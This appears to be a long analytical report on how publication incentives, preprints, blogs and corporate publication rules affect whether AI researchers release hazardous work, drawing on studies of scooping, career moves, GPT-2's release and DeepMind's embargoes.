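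Across all the races, losing papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but they were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. The citation gap shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journals, so most of it came from losing papers being published in weaker journals. These figures would overstate the penalty for losing if better teams won more often, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict from rank or experience. The loser still received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were far from the winner-take-all contests that many economists assume.

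Structural biologists greatly overestimate their risk of being beaten to publication. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of this happening between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the archive's records. They also expected that being beaten would reduce their citations by 59%. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and produced significantly lower-quality work.

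In structural biology, a protein has one correct structure, so the second paper adds little beyond confirmation. Two AI teams can tackle the same problem with different methods and both have something to report, although two teams that discover the same weakness in a model are closer to the protein case. Another difference is that structural biologists seldom use preprints, with 80% in the survey saying they rarely if ever shared their findings that way before publication.

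AI researchers lose little priority to slow conference review, because they can post a preprint first. A rule that also delayed preprints would expose them to a loss like the biologists', though probably not of the same size. If AI researchers also overestimate the risk of being scooped, they may resist even a short delay that would do them little harm on average.

### The price of staying silent

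Employers can also pay scientists not to publish. The economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that firms restricting publication offer higher wages, so scientists who choose the freedom to publish accept lower pay. Sauermann and Roach build on this work in *The Price of Silence*. Researchers need to compare offers made to the same person, because more capable scientists may attract both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide the trade-off.

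An average like this can hide very different preferences. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that allowed publication and from similar companies that restricted it. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, while others wanted none or seemed to regard writing papers as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, found that over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others would hardly give it up for any amount of money.

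Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, asked for more money to give up publishing. A company can therefore save money on keeping its results secret by hiring people who care little about papers, but it may end up with weaker researchers. These are stated preferences from surveys that predate the AI hiring boom, and the pay AI companies now offer may have changed many minds.

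In the life-science survey, scientists who valued papers mainly for their use in the job market needed a smaller premium to give them up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This partly supports the institute's argument, because a conference or an employer can probably use incentives to persuade career-minded researchers to drop a hazardous paper. It also partly weakens the argument, because researchers who believe in open knowledge are harder to persuade this way and are the most likely to release a refused paper anyway.

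### From doctoral applicant to industry scientist

The value of one more paper changes over a career. A doctoral applicant with no publications probably gains a lot from a first accepted paper, but Miserocchi and colleagues studied jobs rather than admissions, so their data can't confirm this. They did find that AI papers were associated with moves to top firms even among people without a PhD, which gives an applicant a reason to publish whether or not a university admits them.

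*Science PhD Career Preferences* (Sauermann and Roach, 2012) found, in a survey of doctoral students in the life sciences, physics and chemistry at leading American universities, that academic careers became less attractive to students over the course of the PhD, although advisers strongly encouraged these careers. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that students who prefer industry tend to have a weaker "taste for science" and to care more about salary and resources. In AI, students who prefer industry still have good reason to want a paper accepted, since it can lead to a job there.

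Postdocs face much the same pressure, usually on a short contract. Hill and Stein's results suggest that newcomers also lose more by coming second. After losing a race to publish, novice scientists received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. A postdoc may therefore find it much harder than a senior colleague to hold a paper back for six months.

Tenure-track academics still have to build the record their university will judge them on, while tenured professors have far more freedom to leave a paper unpublished. That freedom may be smaller in practice, because their co-authors often include students and postdocs who need the paper. Academics of all ranks can also use papers to move to industry. In the year after they published an AI paper, their chance of moving to a top firm was 0.8 percentage points higher, more than double the average.

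Scientists at smaller companies who published an AI paper were 1.5 percentage points more likely to move to a top firm the next year, about twice the usual rate. At the top firms, Miserocchi and colleagues found no link between publishing and staying. Publishing there was associated with returning to academia, so papers may be most useful to people who are thinking of leaving.

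## How preprints, blogs and code earn credit without peer review

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's argument holds only if informal release does little for a researcher's career. The ICLR data don't show how much a public manuscript helps a career if it isn't accepted. In AI, an unreviewed manuscript can help a good deal, and researchers have gained citations, credit for being first and apparently jobs from work that no reviewer had approved.

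### Preprints and their readers

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted about 1,000 preprints a month in arXiv's AI category in early 2021 and over 4,000 a month by mid-2025. The yearly total grew about 3.6 times, from 12,520 to 44,832. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about 2.3 times between 2020 and 2025, so preprints seem to have grown faster than submissions for peer review. Some of the rise in preprints may come from authors applying the AI label more freely.

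The same data help test the institute's premise that universities and companies employ most of the people who matter. Of the 2025 preprints, 18,335 came only from universities, 2,594 only from companies, and 7,441 from both together. Maganur and Kejriwal could not automatically identify the affiliations of the other 16,462, more than a third of the total. They checked 50 such preprints from each year by hand and found that most came from universities. However, they sorted every paper they checked into academic, industry or mixed, with no category for people who work alone. The count supports the premise for most AI research but doesn't show how many preprints come from independent researchers.

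The best-known figures on how many conference papers are public before acceptance date from 2017, when Charles Sutton and Linan Gong studied arXiv's popularity in computer science. They matched papers from selective conferences with preprints on the server and found over 60% of published machine learning papers there. Across all areas of computer science, 56% of the 2017 papers with an arXiv copy had been posted before or during peer review. If that share also held in machine learning, about a third of accepted papers in the field were public before acceptance. The figure is probably higher now, given the growth in preprints. It also covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how often authors had already posted work that a conference rejected.

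If a paper is posted as a preprint first, any conference screening for harm happens after its contents are public. The only outside check before posting is the preprint server's basic screening of submissions.

In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) found that papers at top computer science conferences posted online before the acceptance notice received 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted after it, adjusting for venue, the authors' standing and time online. They stress that the finding is not causal, and authors may well post their most promising work early.

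Posting early also does not seem to reduce a paper's chance of conference acceptance enough to make waiting worthwhile. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that early posting may have a small effect on acceptance.

More than 120 new AI preprints appear each day, so making a paper public does not guarantee readers, and which papers get read depends partly on social media. Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Tweets to Citations*, studied over 8,000 papers shared by two popular X accounts whose owners post daily selections of new machine learning research. The median shared paper had two to three times as many citations as similar papers the accounts had not shared. The comparison papers were matched on nine characteristics, but the two curators may select for quality that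 those characteristics don't capture. Even if their posts caused only half the gap, two people with no editorial post can bring a preprint many readers, which casts doubt on the institute's expectation that refused work would get "minimal attention".

### Methods that spread without a paper

The strongest evidence against the "limited use" premise comes from a few technical methods that leading companies adopted from blogs and forums.

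One example is Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of a training program that calculates how to change a model's weights at each step. Muon keeps a running average of recent changes as a matrix and evens out the strength of its different directions, so directions that ordinary training would barely use get a full-sized step. If the averaged update is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, Muon applies roughly UVᵀ. The blogger chizkidd (2026) explains that the name stands for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Newton-Schulz is the quick approximation that evens out the strengths.

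Keller Jordan developed the Muon training method for a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35, and they ask people who use the code to cite a blog post. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then adapted the method for large-scale training and described the work in a 2025 preprint, which the blogger calwoo summarises. According to varunneal, who writes about the contest, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 both used Muon.

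Jordan skipped the formal paper on purpose. varunneal quotes him as seeing no relationship between the ability to publish good-looking results about an optimiser and whether it works. "I only trust speedruns," he added. He now works at OpenAI, and his co-author Yuchen Jin wrote on X in 2025 that the blog post had got him the job. But that is a colleague's account, and OpenAI could also have considered Jordan's earlier peer-reviewed papers, including one at ICLR in 2023.

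The Muon optimizer could earn credit without peer review because other people can rerun the code and time it. Some hazardous research is also easy to check. A reader can often test a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, within minutes. Researchers who publish jailbreaks may therefore need a conference's approval less than researchers whose claims take months to check.

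A speed record shows that a method works, but not why. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) argues that updates with random or even inverted strengths do just as well. If so, Muon's success can't be explained by its evening out of update strengths. Academic researchers are still examining Muon long after companies adopted it.

Rotary position embeddings have a similar history. A language model needs information about word order. Jianlin Su's method groups the numbers that represent a word into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position. A word at position m turns by mθ and a word at position n by nθ, so when the model compares the two, position enters only through the difference, (m − n)θ, which depends on the distance between the words.

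Su set out the idea in Chinese on his own blog in early 2021 and posted a preprint that April. The same month EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, published an English explanation on its website for a wider audience. Meta used the method in its LLaMA models in 2023. The paper appeared in a journal, *Neurocomputing*, only in 2024, when much of the industry already relied on the method. Su later joined Moonshot AI, where he wrote an article on why the company had chosen Muon, another method published in a blog post. It isn't public whether his own blog led to that job.

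The third case began with a limitation of Su's method. A model trained on short texts fails on long ones because they involve larger rotations than any in its training. In June 2023 a hobbyist writing under the pseudonym kaiokendev described a fix on a blog, compressing the positions of a long text into the range used in training. Within days, researchers at Meta released a paper on the same idea and cited the blog post as concurrent work. The citation gave a hobbyist with no institution a share of the credit for originating the idea.

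Bowen Peng, writing as "bloc97", posted an improved version on Reddit that month. He stretched the slow rotations a lot and the fast ones very little. This preserved the information about which words are next to each other, and the method worked without further training. Jeffrey Quesnelle posted a variant there soon after. The two then wrote a paper with two colleagues on a further refinement, YaRN, and ICLR accepted it for 2024. Peng and Quesnelle earned credit first for their informal posts and then, less than a year later, for a formal paper.

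These cases were chosen because they succeeded. Thousands of people post methods on blogs and Reddit every year, and nobody records how many get a citation or a job offer from it. The cases prove that informal work can make a reputation, but they don't show how often it does, which is what matters to a researcher deciding what to do with a refused paper. All three methods also made models cheaper or better, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt them. A hazardous finding may appeal to fewer reputable people and companies.

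### Three decisions about GPT-2

In 2019, three teams had to decide whether to release a language model that many people considered hazardous, and none of them had a conference acceptance at stake.

OpenAI published its GPT-2 report on its own website in February 2019 and never published it in a conference or journal, yet it has become one of the most cited documents in the field. OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model, which brought far more press coverage than a technical report usually gets. It still kept its claim to priority, because the report described the results and outsiders could try the approach on a small version. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It therefore lost little credit through the staged release, though it lost some goodwill among researchers who suspected a publicity stunt.

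In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it on 1 July. He had no paper at stake and no employer to stop him, and a release was likely to bring him attention and advance the case for openness. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he changed his mind and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He now thought a release would make it harder for any laboratory to take its time over a safety decision, because a rival's copy would always pressure it to act. His model also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

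Leahy's restraint earned him a reputation too. His essay circulated widely among people who worried about AI risk. After weighing this one case, he had let other people persuade him, but he hadn't turned against release in general. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI to release open models.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University students, did release their replication in August. They meant it to show that withholding the model was futile, and by their own estimate it cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had by then released a version half the size of the full model, so the students' release added less than it would have in February. To train their model, they had built OpenWebText, an imitation of the training data that OpenAI had kept private. Other researchers, including a team at Facebook, used OpenWebText and cited them for it.

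The institute would expect people outside the formal channel to have little reason to release anything. Gokaslan and Cohen had reasons to release their work, and they also earned citations. Leahy had much the same reasons but held back, which suggests that a direct conversation can sometimes persuade someone not to release work when a conference's rules can't, though three cases are too few to show how often.

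### Forums with their own reputation

Many readers of Leahy's essay came from the AI safety community, which has its own ways of awarding credit. Much AI safety research first appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers vote on posts and other researchers criticise the work in public comments. Each author has a score based on these votes. People who hire and give grants in AI safety read these sites, and a researcher can build a career in the field with few or no formal papers.

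Contributors disagree about whether that is healthy. Those who favour academic venues say that forum authors put too little effort into clarity, repeat work done elsewhere, and never learn to write for reviewers. In their view, publication is a public good. The author does the work of writing a careful paper while others get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will write too few. Outsiders also say that the forums are closed off from the rest of the field.

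Critics of conference publication object mainly to the time it takes. Getting a result into a machine learning conference can halve the amount of research a person does and distort their choice of topic. A blog post without jargon might reach the same readers with far less effort. Defenders of the forums also point out that academics chase impressive publication records at the expense of progress. Both camps see merit in a compromise, posting a preprint without peer review, which is the kind of release the institute left out.

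A conference rejection does little harm to researchers whose money and standing come entirely from this community, so the institute's incentive barely affects them. They face a different incentive because many of their readers fear catastrophic AI, and an author who published something plainly dangerous would probably lose standing with the people who fund and hire in the field. How well this works depends on whether readers recognise the danger and agree about it.

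Some members of the community now want a formal channel of their own, and in 2026 a group announced a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It will begin with theoretical and conceptual work, which conferences tend to serve badly because it seldom improves benchmark scores. The organisers plan to pay and name reviewers, and to publish with each paper the reviewers' summary of its limits and who should read it. They hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission, and they want reviewing and editing to count towards career advancement.

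If employers come to respect the journal, forum authors will have something to lose if it rejects their papers, much as the institute's argument requires. But the organisers plan an ethics review only for demonstrable, immediate harms, because they don't think an academic venue should rely much on its guesses about a paper's long-term effects. The journal could therefore accept a paper that might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, even though its founders worry about that outcome.

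### Companies as their own publishers

OpenAI has relied on its own website to publish research since GPT-2, and in 2026 it published mathematics there on a scale that no journal could have handled. Most of this research is not hazardous, but it shows how much credit a company can collect before outsiders check anything, and what outsiders can do afterwards.

In August OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages, presented in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company first claimed that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians soon objected. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof about packing balls in high dimensions used an argument from a 2016 paper of his without credit, which he called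 research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute ideas properly in the group theory result, but that the company had not done so in its publicity. OpenAI said it met the standards expected of human mathematicians, promised small updates and corrected the claim about a decade without progress. A referee in the right field might have caught both problems before release.

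On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this. In an open letter, 25 leading mathematicians complained of solutions announced in a rush, with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

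The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), warns that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to finish it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. If he is right, sharing half-finished ideas informally becomes riskier. But researchers with a finished result have a reason to post it at once, before any review for safety or correctness, because a rival could quickly catch up.

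The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI put 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, so if each family counts as one problem, fewer than one attempt in ten led to a manuscript. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

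The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one undermined the two built on it, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only what people found within a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and thought seven of them relevant, with only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

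Other mathematicians were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard University told reporters that the release had opened a new era, and thezvi collects similar reactions from specialists in number theory and quantum computing. OpenAI itself called the manuscripts they praised raw research data. A company with a strong record can evidently get serious attention from experts without a journal's approval, and those experts then referee the work in their own time.

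Criticism changed how OpenAI published. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, it set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. For the October release, OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

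OpenAI also didn't follow the more basic advice at the start of the advisory group's statement, that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all. The Association for Human Mathematics stressed the same point in its own protest. The association, which reportedly has 752 members, called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The advisory group's recommendations were not enforced, and OpenAI followed the ones that required little sacrifice.

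Three weeks later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 26 October it said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics and also carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, a sensible precaution after the sign error. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so it got publicity while mathematicians outside the committee had nothing to check. Many of them withheld judgement, and therefore the recognition that a priority claim depends on.

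## Careers inside companies that restrict publication

An accepted paper can help a researcher get a job at a leading AI company. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's argument also depends on companies continuing to reward papers after they hire her, as universities do. If companies reward something else, a conference rejection does little harm to her career.

### Why companies let their staff publish

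For about a decade, the big technology companies published much of their AI research, even though they had reason to keep useful discoveries to themselves. Hiring explains much of this. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, recalls that the companies lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. A professor who took such an offer could keep building the publication record that a university would look for if she ever wanted to return.

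Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was unusually frank about this motive in an email to Elon Musk on 2 January 2016, which the website Internal Tech Emails reproduces. He argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because otherwise someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use its research to build an unsafe system. Until then, he thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. OpenAI (2024) released its emails with Musk that March, while fighting a lawsuit he had brought, and this one helped its case by showing that it had planned from the start to become less open. The remark about recruitment is easier to believe because it is more of an admission.

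If openness is mainly a way to attract staff, a company will probably drop it once money or fame attracts enough of them.

Papers also bring a company reputation and outside help. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, became famous through published systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Albergotti illustrates outside help with a new kind of processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because it had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard about the idea five years later and spent years developing it with government money, and chips of this kind now run in practically every smartphone.

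Rivals can use published work too. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used that design to build GPT. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest AI companies are building on work from Google or universities.

### What researchers produce after they move

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) compared academics who left for industry with academics who moved to another university. They chose this comparison because researchers who join a company may publish less for reasons that have little to do with the company, such as the time it takes to move or differences between people who change jobs and people who stay.

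Their working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. They matched published researchers to confidential Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. This let them keep track of people who stopped publishing, which a study based only on papers could not do.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia with researchers who moved between universities, using moves between 2004 and 2018. The leavers had worked in academia for the four years before the move and worked outside it for the four years after. The comparison group worked in academia for all eight years. The study compared people of the same age, in the same field and the same year. It left out the year before the move, when somebody looking for a job may already be working less. The table gives the leavers' average before the move and how much it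 had changed three years afterwards, relative to the comparison group.

| Yearly outcome | Before leaving academia | Relative change three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.1 | about 65% fewer |
| Chance of publishing any paper | 65% | 30 percentage points lower |
| Patents | 0.06 | 530% more |
| Chance of getting any patent | 4% | 6 percentage points higher |
| Earnings | – | 63% higher |

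Applied to the leavers' own averages, the estimates amount to about 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year. The rise in patents is larger in relative terms because it starts from almost nothing. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly two to eighteen times the level expected without the move.

The results for papers and pay are much more certain, and together they suggest that AI companies pay a lot for something other than papers. The same move raised earnings by only 23% among scientists in general. Part of the AI premium could compensate researchers for publishing less, since many scientists want extra money to give up the freedom to publish.

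The researchers who left for companies may also have cared less about papers to begin with. Before moving, they published 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for those who moved between universities. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' trends had diverged before the move. But researchers who are tired of writing papers are presumably more likely to choose a company, and comparing people who moved can't fully rule this out.

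All of these moves happened by 2018, when companies were still promising academics that they could publish, so no embargo was in place when output fell by about two-thirds. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall using different data. Researchers who joined after the rules tightened may publish even less, but neither study covers enough of them to tell.

The totals for the whole field show the same gap. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in the study worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, but industry's share of AI papers had risen only from 27% to 32%. On those figures, the average academic produced about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period and about 4.5 times as many at the end. The comparison is rough because "industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. The figures fit the institute's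 first premise, that the capable people mostly belong to universities and companies, but the larger group, industry, publishes less.

### Industry's share of the main conferences

Company researchers have also become a smaller part of the conferences that the institute hoped would enforce its rules. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has fallen noticeably since a peak between 2018 and 2021, although it rose over the decade as a whole.

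Companies' share of papers could have fallen even while they published more each year, because the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024 and universities' output may have grown faster. The decline in share also began before the best-known publication rules, so those rules can't be the whole explanation.

The papers that companies do publish have become more open. From 2018 onwards, papers with an industry author generally documented their code, data and experiments more thoroughly than purely academic ones, reversing the earlier pattern. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be largely academic research by people with academic habits, or work whose code no longer gives the company an advantage. If so, the industry research presented at conferences is mostly work that companies lose little by sharing.

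Joint work with universities probably raises industry's share of published papers. Maganur and Kejriwal found that about three-quarters of 2025 AI preprints with a company author also had a university author, counting only preprints whose authors' employers they could identify. A student coauthor may badly need a paper to be accepted even if the company researcher cares little about it.

### Rules at Google, DeepMind and Meta

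In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google began letting its researchers release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and it worried that some of them had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

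DeepMind then added a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, according to an April 2025 Financial Times story that Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces in part. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

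The Financial Times based its account on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine a project like AlphaFold coming out so readily under the new rules. Her concern goes further than the reported embargo, which covers commercially important generative AI and might still allow a protein model to be published quickly.

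In early 2024 Albergotti described Meta as the one big company that made its research public. In 2025 Meta began requiring an additional review before its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, could publish. The Information reported that some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom, and that Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to products. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory in 2013, told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist.

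Meta disputed part of this. heise online's *FAIR* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". That may be true even if the new review exists, since a review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without blocking any. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links LeCun's thoughts of leaving partly to another grievance, the choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group.

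Delays and refusals affect a career quite differently. Suppose a researcher stays at a company for three years and finishes a paper every six months. Under a six-month embargo, five of her six papers are public on the day she leaves, and the last follows half a year later. If reviewers instead block one paper in three, only four ever appear. Requiring several people to approve each paper can easily produce a refusal rate that high. If three reviewers each approve 80% of papers and decide independently, only about half of the papers pass all three.

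The six-month embargo mainly threatens a researcher's claim to have been first, because a rival could post the same idea as a preprint before it ends. Google's 2023 rule is harder to plan around, because the release date depends on product teams whose schedules she doesn't control.

### When a commercial review stops safety research

Companies wrote these rules mainly to protect commercially sensitive research, but the rules also affect work on how AI systems fail. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back research that showed weaker performance by Google's own models or highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming "hostile".

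A paper on a vulnerability in a rival's model might be hazardous until the rival fixes the flaw. After that it is much less dangerous and still useful, since other developers can check their own models for the same weakness. A reviewer concerned about relations between companies might object as strongly as before. Warning the rival privately would protect its users, but other developers would not learn about the flaw.

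Commercial review can also miss hazardous work. For example, a paper on a new way to write convincing disinformation may reveal nothing about the company's products and cause it no embarrassment. Reviewers who consider only competitors and reputation would approve it.

Some of this secrecy may still make the public safer. An embargo on new training methods slows everyone who might copy them, including people who would misuse the result. Sutskever argued more broadly in 2023 that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research because sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to open up. But a company has no commercial reason to extend an embargo after its rivals catch up, even if the method is still just as dangerous.

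Albergotti reports that Anthropic committed to publishing all its safety research while withholding findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. This policy should allow the kind of paper that DeepMind reportedly blocked. Someone must still decide which category a paper belongs in, and many belong in both. For example, a paper on a new way to break a model's safeguards is safety research, but it also shows readers how to break them.

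### Whether researchers leave over it

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems so that others can defend them, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, after seven years, over restrictions on publication. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), posted on his website, he writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He also wants scientific papers to describe results plainly, without promotional language or legalistic hedging.

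Carlini published enough papers that a count of them would not have revealed a problem, so conference statistics probably understate how much these rules hinder researchers. A less stubborn or less famous colleague might have written about something else.

Carlini considered starting a nonprofit and briefly considered applying for a university post, but he chose Anthropic, another company that trains large models and doesn't publish everything. He thought he could have more influence there over models before their release, and he expected it to be easy to leave if he had made a mistake. He talked to Anthropic staff for more than twenty hours and concluded that they shared his views on publishing security work. He admits that he received some special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He could bargain over publication because several employers and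 funders wanted him, which he calls a privilege.

Other DeepMind researchers made similar complaints anonymously. ITdaily repeats a quote from the Financial Times report in which one of them called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and says the restrictions were the direct reason some people left. These accounts show that some researchers have this motive, but not how common it is.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, has better numbers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later.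 Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall because more people leave or because the company hires fewer. If a laboratory goes from 120 hires and 10 departures to 60 hires and 30 departures, its ratio falls from 12:1 to 2:1, although departures have only tripled. DeepMind's regional share could also have dropped because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding quickly. DeepMind's research and engineering staff has still grown by about 27% a year since 2022.

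Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year but 15.6% of those who joined. This fits Zeki's suggestion, because the embargo on generative AI papers would have affected these specialists most. But rival companies also want them most, so high offers would produce the same pattern.

Five current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, poor morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds a staff revolt over defence work and a new Gemini model that missed three release deadlines. Any of these could persuade someone to leave even a laboratory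 that published everything.

Where people went after leaving DeepMind is the strongest evidence that publication restrictions were not the main reason they left. Of those who left in the past year, 60% joined Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%), all of which keep important research secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found companies across the industry withholding key information. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. Researchers who wanted above all to publish freely would have avoided at least some of these employers. Anthropic's policy on safety research may have attracted people like Carlini, but it is unlikely to explain growth on this scale.

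Staff may mind losing a freedom more than never having had it. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and then "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". People who join now know what to expect, so the sharpest complaints may fade as longer-serving staff leave, even if the rules stay the same.

The number of departures also understates researchers' unhappiness, because quitting can mean a long wait before the next job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior DeepMind researchers who resign must spend up to a year on paid leave before they can work for anyone else. A researcher who quits over a six-month publication embargo could therefore spend a year away from the field.

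### What takes the place of papers

Of the rewards that replace publication, money is the easiest to measure. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000 (all in 2015 dollars). These figures exclude share options that employees have not yet used and later gains on shares, so they probably understate the gap at companies whose value has risen sharply.

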